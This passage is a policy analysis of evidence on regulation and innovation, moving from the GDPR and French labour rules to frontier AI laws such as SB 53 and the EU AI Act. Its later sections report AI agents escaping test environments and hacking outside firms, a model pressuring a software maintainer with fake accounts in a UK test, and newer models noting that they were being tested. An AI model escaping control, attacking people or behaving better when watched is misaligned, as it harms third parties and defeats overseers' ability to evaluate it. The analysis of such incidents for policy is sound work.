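*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) applies one method to three EU packages, which makes them easier to compare. It uses a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and identifies the field each package targets: privacy technology for the GDPR, climate technology for the Green Deal (the EU's climate program, announced in 2019) and machine learning for the AI Act. It then compares the average number of applications before and after each package.

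| Package | EU growth | US growth | Rest of the world | EU, "high quality" only | US, "high quality" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% | +70.9% | +44.2% |
| Green Deal | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% | +20.5% | +8.2% |
| AI Act | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% | +126.7% | +104.9% |

European patenting rose after all three packages, and Tomić and Dragičević conclude that none of them suppressed innovation. They think the GDPR discouraged low-value applications while better ones increased.

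A rise in patenting is weak evidence on its own, because patenting in these fields was growing everywhere. For every 100 privacy patents the EU had before the GDPR, it had about 123 afterwards, 17 percent short of the 147 it would have had if it had matched US growth. EU patenting also grew more slowly than the rest of the world's in all three fields.

Their more careful test of the GDPR compared the EU with a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had followed a similar path before 2018. Privacy technology's share of EU patents then fell 4.6 percentage points relative to the mix. To judge whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation for 11 other countries, and the EU's fall ranked third of the twelve. That gives a p-value of 3 in 12, or 25 percent, which they call not significant. But the lowest p-value possible with twelve results is 1 in 12, or 8 percent,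 so the test could not have met the usual 5 percent cutoff.

The finding on quality depends on an odd definition, which counts a patent as high quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. A patent from a team in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany qualifies, while one from an equally good team in three American states would not. Any growth in cooperation between European countries would therefore look like growth in quality.

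Patent counts also leave out much of what the GDPR affected. The privacy patents cover computer security and cryptography, which the law gives firms a reason to buy. They don't cover apps that developers never launched, so the fall in new apps that Janßen and colleagues found could be real even if privacy patents increased.

The other two packages provide little evidence about the effects of regulation. For the AI Act, the "after" period is just 2021, when the Commission proposed the law. The EU adopted it in 2024, so no firm had to comply in 2021. The Green Deal came with large subsidies, which increased so closely in step with the rules that Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects. They treat the GDPR as the cleanest case because it had no matching subsidies.

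Patent records have also been used to test the claim that European inventors end up working for American companies. In 2022, US residents contributed the equivalent of 98 AI patents to EU applicants, and EU residents contributed the equivalent of 77 to US applicants. But patent records give an inventor's current address, so a researcher who has moved from Paris to California counts as American.

Tomić and Dragičević compared 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and estimated that strict regulation explains 1.7 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States, with a margin of error from −4.0 to 9.7. They attributed much larger shares to fragmented capital markets (51 percent), the mix of industries (48 percent) and public research spending (34 percent). The gap grew from 0.82 percent of GDP to 1.40 percent over those years, and its growth did not speed up when any of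 the three packages arrived.

All the estimated shares add up to about 155 percent, so they are not parts of a whole. The measure of strictness is an OECD index of product market regulation, which mainly covers barriers to competition rather than privacy or safety. The estimate is therefore fair evidence against blaming Europe's lag on red tape in general, but it cannot show what effect the GDPR or any safety rule had.

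### The French threshold

Research on French labour law can compare regulated firms with similar firms in the same country that fall just outside the rules, a comparison group that research on the GDPR lacks. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) covers 182,347 firms, most with 10 to 100 employees, from 1994 to 2007.

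Larger firms were more likely to patent, but the share with a patent dipped among firms with just under 50 employees. A firm of that size has less reason to invent if success would push it over the 50-employee threshold. To check this, Aghion and colleagues looked at how manufacturers' patenting responded when demand grew in their export markets. A 10 percent increase in demand raised patents by about 1.1 percent on average, but by far less at firms with 45 to 49 employees.

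They then estimated the cost to the whole economy by treating the rules as a tax on profits at a rate τ. Patenting rises with size 5.1 percent less steeply above the threshold than below it. In their model, the ratio of the two slopes gives the tax:

(1 − τ)² = 0.949, so τ ≈ 0.026

A tax of 2.6 percent would cut innovation by 5.7 percent and reduce annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. This estimate is much less certain than the dip, because the difference between the slopes is smaller than its margin of error. When the team redrew the slopes at random to reflect that uncertainty, the middle half of the results ranged from a 1 to a 10 percent loss of innovation.

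The rules reduced only incremental inventions, perhaps because a firm that crosses the threshold wants a gain large enough to justify it. Blind and colleagues' survey of German firms suggested that the GDPR had the opposite effect, shifting firms away from radical innovation. Neither result is a safe guide to whether regulation in general makes research more or less radical.

The study concerns labour rules and did not measure what workers gained from them, but it does show that a rule can slow invention without restricting any technology. It also shows the limits of patents as a measure of innovation, since only 4,084 of the firms, about 2 percent, filed a patent in 14 years. Aghion and colleagues call patents a much noisier measure outside manufacturing, and some of the GDPR's heaviest costs fell on software and services.

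### The British review

The British government asked Christopher Decker, an Oxford economist, to compare prescriptive rules with rules that set goals, from measurable performance standards to broad duties such as driving safely. In *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (2018), he found little systematic evidence on which works better, as the National Academies committee did that year. Like the regulators that committee studied, Britain's workplace safety regulator mixes types of rule. It sets broad goals but backs some with official codes, and a firm that does not follow a code must show that it complied in another way.

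Decker's Montana example shows what can go wrong with a vague goal. From 1995 to 1998 the state replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Residents drove much as before, but some visitors drove faster, and disputes between drivers and police over what the words meant created a backlog in the courts.

New Zealand made a larger change in the early 1990s, when it replaced detailed building codes with broad objectives and let private certifiers approve the work. Builders innovated, partly by adopting cheap, untested methods. About 42,000 homes turned out not to be weathertight, at an estimated cost of $11.3 billion. Decker blames both the broad objectives and weak accountability, so the episode does not show that clear, testable goals would have failed.

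### New and old technologies

Some of the other device evidence fits Rogers's argument that review matters less once people understand a technology. The extra American trials seem to have helped European doctors learn about stents, whose quality varied widely, but not about angioplasty balloons. Lighter review also increased patents most among young device types.

In the car cases, the age of the design seems to matter more than the age of the product. Headlights were an old technology, but the American standard blocked adaptive beams, which were a new design. Stability control was already a proven design when NHTSA proposed to require it.

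A technology's age explains the effects on innovation better than the effects on harm. Rogers's estimates of the age at which lighter review becomes safe are very uncertain, and no other case offers a comparable test. Age cannot be the only influence on innovation, because French labour rules reduced patenting regardless of the technology.

### Whether anyone can measure the harm

The most convincing reductions in harm involve things that people outside the firm can measure, such as road deaths or lead in blood. This pattern may be partly an illusion, because researchers can more easily detect a fall in something measurable. A fair test has to compare results under the same law.

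Two such comparisons support the idea that measurement itself helps. *Salmonella* on American chicken fell when government tests put more pressure on plants and rose when that pressure eased, although the plants had safety plans throughout. Reporting fees and penalties seemed to matter only for toxic chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Leaks in New Zealand's homes appeared only after people had moved in, too late for an inspector to enforce the objective.

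This is the best-supported explanation for differences in harm, although the chicken data have no control group. It does not explain differences in innovation. Car deaths are easy to count, but nobody knows how much the standards affected invention.

### Whether courts can make firms pay

Rogers argues that lawsuits took over from FDA review when devices moved to Class I. The other cases give this idea mixed support. Lawsuits did not prompt carmakers to put stability control on every vehicle before a rule required it. CNIL argues that companies left to regulate themselves invest too little in cybersecurity, which is plausible where victims cannot tell which company's breach exposed their data. Chemical companies patented close relatives of banned substances, and an illness that appears decades later is hard to trace to one manufacturer.

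But these examples fit the measurement explanation equally well. A court has to establish who caused an injury, so harms that regulators cannot measure are usually also hard to sue over. Only the device study tries to separate the two explanations, using a change in liability whose date is disputed. The evidence that courts explain the differences is therefore weak.

### Fixed costs and small firms

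The most consistent pattern across the cases is that fixed costs fall hardest on small or inexperienced firms. *Safety regulation*, a Mercatus Center paper by Hale, Borys and Adams, cites an estimate that compliance costs small firms 30 to 36 percent more per employee than large ones.

As with the GDPR, the rules for devices seem to have burdened small firms most. After device types moved to a less strictly regulated class, the smallest third of listed companies increased their patenting most. Rogers found no correlation between a firm's size and its experience with the FDA, so lack of money and inexperience with the agency seem to be separate handicaps.

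This could explain why researchers found large effects on new apps and devices, where many products come from newcomers. Car standards may have discouraged fewer firms, since large manufacturers dominate the American market. The comparison is only suggestive because innovation in cars is poorly measured.

Fixed costs also weaken the usual claim that flexible rules are better for innovators. Decker cites an estimate that small British firms spend almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large organisations do. Some small firms have asked for more prescriptive rules because they cannot afford the expertise to interpret a goal, and others pay consultants who recommend more than the law requires. A process rule may therefore leave a large firm free to experiment but cost a small firm more than a prescriptive rule would.

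Exempting small firms has drawbacks too. The French threshold gives firms a reason to stay small, and small firms can cause a good deal of harm. Serious device injuries fell less at small manufacturers, and Frailey's results suggest that the GDPR protected small organisations from hackers more than large ones. Clearer guidance, such as the FDA's guidelines for types of device, avoids these drawbacks.

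## What the evidence can and cannot say about frontier AI

Three American states and the European Union now regulate the companies that build frontier AI, mainly through process rules. The US government has no such law, but in 2026 it influenced when two companies could offer their newest models. The state and EU rules are too new for anyone to have studied them as researchers have studied rules for cars or medical devices, so predictions about them rest largely on evidence from older industries.

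### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties and must write, publish and follow a safety plan.

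The plan must cover catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, because a model did one of the following:

- gave expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

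A company must describe how it decides whether a model could do these things, what protections it adds and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover models that only its own staff use. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 is a process rule that covers the whole of a large risk. Unlike the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, it requires companies to carry out their plans. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that finds a safeguard too expensive could therefore drop it from the plan. The law sets no limit on a model's risk, and companies can release models without the state's permission.

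New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the act copies California's plan requirement and thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The act also creates an oversight office that can write further rules. Large developers pay the office's costs under the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

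Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### Rules from Brussels and Washington

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through society. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models and order corrections, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

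A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and companies that sign the code can show compliance by following it, with less paperwork than by other routes (European Commission). The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed. The code works much like the official codes that support Britain's broad workplace safety duties.

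American federal policy is harder to classify. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to new models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models, which forced the company to withdraw them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, only to a small group of partners. The government approved a wider launch about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

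Adam Conner, who wrote that article, made the same argument in the legal publication Lawfare. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. The order creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block one that Congress had not authorized.

Nobody outside the government and the companies knows what rule the federal reviews enforce, so the system has no clear place on the grid.

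| Rule | Type | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), since January 2026 | Process rule | Attorney general, after a suspected violation | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Process rule | New oversight office and attorney general | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois law, from January 2027 | Process rule | Independent auditor from 2028 | $3 million for repeat violations |
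| AI Act (EU), enforceable since August 2026 | Process rule with a detailed code | Commission, which can test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if higher |
| Federal access before release (US) | Unpublished | Federal officials | Unpublished, but officials have used export controls |

### First results

The earliest evidence concerns gaps in the laws. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the victims were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms.

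SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack because of how the law defines an incident. A company must report only if somebody dies or is hurt, if a catastrophe happens, or if a model deceives its own developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in at another firm that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion will usually meet none of these tests. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill before signing SB 53.

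The European rules are broader, but their reach is also in dispute. The Commission has asked both companies for explanations and could open formal investigations in December. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. At a panel on the incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said companies' voluntary reports were insufficient and called for compulsory reporting and a power to investigate.

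These cases show that SB 53's incident reporting was too narrow to capture the first serious failures of AI agents, but not whether the law's safety plans reduced the number of failures.

The only direct evidence on innovation is two short delays. Anthropic's models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July, and GPT-5.6 reached the general public about two weeks late. By comparison, the lighter of the two FDA review routes delays a medical device by ten months on average. There is no public evidence on whether either delay prevented harm.

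### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Economists have studied one earlier restriction on AI more carefully. On 31 March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator, acting under the GDPR, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. No other European country did the same, so researchers had a control group, which studies of the GDPR usually lack.

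In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They used difference-in-differences to compare the hourly output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe, with data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for evading internet blocks.

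A fall of half is hard to believe. ChatGPT was four months old, and even if half of Italian programmers had relied on it, they would all have had to stop working to halve total output. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 people and instead reported that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks.

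The safest conclusion is that a sudden ban disrupted some users for a few days and that many of them found ways around it. The research provides little evidence about safety rules for developers, since it measured how people coped without a product, not whether companies invented less. It also did not measure any gain in privacy. Economists cannot easily repeat the method for SB 53, because a company that changes its model testing to comply in California changes it for customers everywhere.

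### What may carry over

Fixed costs will probably burden small AI companies, as they did small app developers and device makers. If a safety plan and its reports cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 10 percent for one with $50 million. The state laws avoid most of this problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the planning duty. Few AI companies would turn away customers to stay under that threshold and avoid a 1 percent cost, although French firms stayed under 50 employees to escape labour rules. Smaller firms may suffer more from sudden decisions about the models they build on, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

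The evidence for outside checks is stronger. Metro-North and the railroad at Lac-Mégantic both had safety plans that their staff did not follow, and the regulator in the Canadian case took years to find out. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly complains that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". That is a little harsh, because a company that breaks its own plan can face a penalty. But the attorney general has to learn of the breach first, and the law provides for no routine inspections. It does protect employees who report violations, and companies must remind the relevant staff of this right at least once a year.

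Illinois's audits may fill this gap, but earlier cases suggest two ways they could fail. California's workplace inspectors achieved little when they checked only the written safety program, so an auditor who reads documents without examining the company's tests may also achieve little. The audits could also fail because companies will choose and pay their auditors, as European device makers do with their notified bodies.

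Experience with chemical regulation suggests that companies may avoid narrow AI rules by making small changes. When regulators restricted BPA, many firms switched to a closely related chemical. A rule against one named model would give its developer a similar reason to release a slightly different one. A company could also avoid a numerical threshold by training a model with just under 10²⁶ operations, much as some American plants cut their chemical use to just below the reporting limit. California's Department of Technology must therefore reconsider the definitions every year. This is a prediction from another industry, and researchers have not yet observed it in AI.

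People who want lighter rules often find Rogers's research on medical devices useful, but it covers types of device with a long record. Among these, the youngest types showed both the largest gains in patents and the strongest signs of added harm. Frontier AI is a young technology, so this evidence suggests both that light rules carry more danger and that strict rules prevent more invention.

### Where the comparison breaks down

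The first difficulty is that AI companies replace their leading models within months. Grennan and Town concluded that stents should go through trials for 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required, which made sense for products that stay in use for years. If an AI company finished a better model every six months and each needed a ten-month review, customers would always be using a model at least ten months old, while the company's own staff worked with one or two newer generations.

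The speed of AI development also makes the effects of rules harder to study. Rogers compared device types over a decade before and after a change in the rules. AI goes through many generations of products in a decade, so any change in accidents after a new law could come from changes in the models rather than the law.

A second problem is that one model has many uses. Regulators can test a car's brakes because every car has to stop, and they can test an AI device that reads medical scans because it has a single purpose. A general-purpose model may write code, answer legal questions and run as an agent inside a company's network. Researchers would struggle to choose a measure of exposure, because a million ordinary conversations may be less dangerous than an hour of unsupervised hacking tests. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, this variety of uses favours process rules over performance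 standards, but it also makes the benefits of a process rule harder to prove.

Control groups are scarce too. The same few companies fall under the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU, so comparing these places will show little about the laws' effects. Chinese developers are outside the state laws if they do no business in those states, but they differ from American developers in too many other ways to be a good comparison. Europe's growth in AI patents is not evidence of the AI Act's effects, because it came before companies had to comply.

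Finally, the harms these laws target would be far larger than the penalties. A company with revenue of $10 billion risks at most $1 million for each violation in California, or 0.01 percent of its revenue. The EU could fine it $300 million. Neither fine would cover the damage from a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, and the company might not have enough money to compensate the victims. Liability and fines therefore give weaker protection against such harms than against defective spinal implants.

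### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose serious AI accidents happen at a rate of one per 100 firm-years, where one firm operating for one year counts as one firm-year. Ten firms over ten years make 100 firm-years, so we should expect one accident. Now suppose a safety rule halves the rate, so that we should expect half an accident. If accidents are independent, the chance of seeing none at all is:

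without the rule: e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

with the rule: e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

A decade without accidents would therefore happen 37 percent of the time even if there were no rule, and 61 percent of the time with a rule that cut the danger in half. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the rule halves accidents or does nothing should end the clean decade only 62 percent confident that it works:

0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.37) ≈ 0.62

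A decade with exactly one accident would be even weaker evidence. Such a decade has a probability of 37 percent without the rule and 30 percent with it. The accident would barely change the odds that the rule works, though critics would probably call the rule a failure.

Researchers would need around 2,000 firm-years of data to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that a rule had halved the accident rate. With ten firms, collecting that much data would take 200 years. Even this estimate assumes that researchers know the accident rate without the rule and that it stays constant, and neither is true for AI.

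Rules could still be worthwhile despite this calculation. At one accident per 100 firm-years, ten firms would have one accident per decade on average, and a rule that halved the rate would prevent one every 20 years. If each accident cost $100 billion, the rule would be worth $5 billion a year. If the true rate were one per 10,000 firm-years, the rule would be worth only $50 million a year. A decade without accidents could occur at either rate, so the decision whether to adopt the rule depends mostly on assumptions that accident records cannot confirm.

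### Near-misses as data

Researchers can learn faster from events that happen more often. Suppose there are 50 near-misses, such as an agent breaking out of a test, for every serious accident. Over four years, ten firms would have about 20 near-misses without the rule and 10 with it. Researchers would learn as much about the rule's effect from those four years of near-misses as from 200 years of accidents, provided that near-misses and accidents have the same causes and fall by the same proportion.

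The best-documented near-miss so far happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

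This incident is more useful than most because the institute could replay it. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Newer Claude models, which the institute also tried, attacked less often. A replay lets researchers count both the harmful acts and the opportunities for them, which they can rarely do for medical devices. They could run the same scenario on every new model and track the rate of attacks.

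However, the newer models also more often generated statements that they were being tested. If models behave better in situations that look like tests, the falling rate exaggerates how much safer the newer ones would be in ordinary use. On the other hand, the safeguards were off during the tests, so the rate may exaggerate the danger of the products that customers use.

The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic are less suitable for statistics because the companies chose what to disclose. A compulsory reporting law would help, but it can distort the count, as the GDPR's breach notifications did. If companies reported 40 percent of near-misses before a law and 80 percent afterwards, while the law halved the true number from 20 to 10, they would report 8 in each period. The law would then appear to have had no effect.

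SB 53 is a poor source of incident data as it stands. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but the data will be anonymized and combined, and the law's narrow definition of an incident will leave out most near-misses. If the first summary lists no incidents, that will be weak evidence that the models were safe. Researchers would learn more if the definition were broad and stable and if they also had some measure of how much companies had used their agents. Federal crash reports on driverless cars lack a comparable measure of use.

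### Approval on the drug-agency model

Some people want a government agency to approve frontier models as the FDA approves medicines. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government decides whether to license the product based at least partly on the results.

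The main argument for requiring approval is that it works before anyone is hurt, which matters most if a harm would be irreversible. It also forces companies to produce evidence. American trials probably taught European doctors which stents worked, although European rules had not required those trials.

But Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly, for four reasons:

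- A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas a model changes when its developer retrains it or connects it to new tools, so it is unclear what product the agency would approve.
- Nobody can list the possible harms of AI and attach probabilities to them, as doctors roughly can for a new heart drug.
- The harm may spread to people who never used the product.
- Several companies may share responsibility for one system, because one trains the model and others adapt it.

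They leave the idea open and expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of these obstacles.

Approval at the point of sale would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, because both the British test and the companies' escapes happened while people were testing models. Supporters could reply that the FDA also controls human trials before approval. An AI agency could control testing too, but it would then have to supervise experiments inside companies, which is a much larger job than reviewing finished products.

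Trials would also have trouble measuring rare events. A stent trial with 1,300 patients can measure common outcomes, such as a second operation. An AI review could establish whether a model can design a weapon or break into a network, but not how often that ability would lead to a disaster.

The US administration has a de facto licensing regime for frontier AI models without published standards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" but accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Stern's research on medical devices supports publishing standards, since FDA approvals became faster once the agency published guidelines. Conner wants Congress to define a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. This would make the present system fairer, but officials would still need to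 know which test results should keep a model off the market.

### Process rules and their critics

Coglianese and Crum compare the process rules they favour to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but protects passers-by only if someone holds the other end. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, also calls compulsory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

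A process rule can cover internal use, the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened. SB 53 requires companies to manage the risks of models they use internally, including models that get around oversight. Companies can do this without waiting for officials to update a list of banned techniques.

The main objection is that companies do not bear all the costs of an accident. This may also be why chemical companies in the Responsible Care program had fewer accidents at their own plants but polluted more. An AI company has good commercial reasons to stop a model from deleting customers' files, but weaker reasons to spend heavily on preventing a rare disaster whose victims would mostly be strangers. Planning duties should therefore work best where safety is profitable, but frontier AI laws mainly target harms that companies have less commercial reason to prevent.

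The older studies of process rules do not resolve this objection. The gap in toxic releases that appeared after the state planning laws did not last, and the *Salmonella* record on American chicken suggests that plans help most when outsiders test the results. The EU has the legal power to run such tests on frontier models, whereas California depends largely on what companies and their employees report.

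### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing the type of rule over time. It contrasts principles, such as a duty to develop safe systems, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities by a set procedure. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they are expensive to enforce and companies cannot be sure what they require.

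Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, supervising closely how companies apply them, and quickly building the regulator's expertise. The requirements should then probably become more specific. This advice assumes that people understand the risks poorly, that safety methods are at an early stage, and that developers are best placed to improve those methods.

Some rules for older technologies have been too specific, such as the American headlight standard, and others too vague, such as New Zealand's building code. New Zealand's leaking homes support the case for close supervision, which lawmakers could easily leave out because it costs money.

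The timetable is the weak part of the proposal. Regulators have to decide when they understand a hazard well enough to write a rule, and companies may resist giving up their freedom. Regulators could address this by writing rules one hazard at a time, in line with the exception that Coglianese and Crum make for well-understood hazards. The agents' escapes in 2026 might already justify specific requirements for isolating a model during hacking tests, while broader questions about a model's goals stay under principles. A strict ban on internet access in tests would limit what evaluators can learn, though, because the UK institute learned how the model behaved towards a real project only because the test was connected to the internet.

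### Acting before the evidence is in

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating can itself be harmful. Regulators would neglect risks that are hard to study, and companies could use the demand to delay action, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries did. Casper and colleagues want the first AI rules to produce evidence, for example by making companies document and share what they know about risks.

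Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, put more weight on basing policy on evidence, but they count historical comparisons, modelling and simulations as evidence along with observed harm. Their principle of "trust but verify" shaped SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a later report on implementing the law, explain that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by generating evidence about the risks.

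The two camps are therefore closer than the dispute suggests, since both support rules that make companies reveal information. They differ more over what governments should require in the meantime. The tobacco comparison is a reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for more research. It is not evidence that the feared AI disasters are likely, whereas by the 1960s researchers had already linked smoking to many deaths.

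The rarity of serious accidents supports Casper and colleagues on one point. Governments that wait for accident statistics to prove that a rule is needed may wait for centuries or until a disaster. For the same reason, a useless rule could stay in force for decades without anyone noticing, which should worry supporters of early rules. The American mirror requirement has survived 12 years of requests to change it, and in that case regulators could at least test the alternative on a track. Lawmakers who act early would need to decide in advance which test results or near-miss rates would lead them to tighten or repeal a rule, because the accident record alone is unlikely to show whether the rule works.
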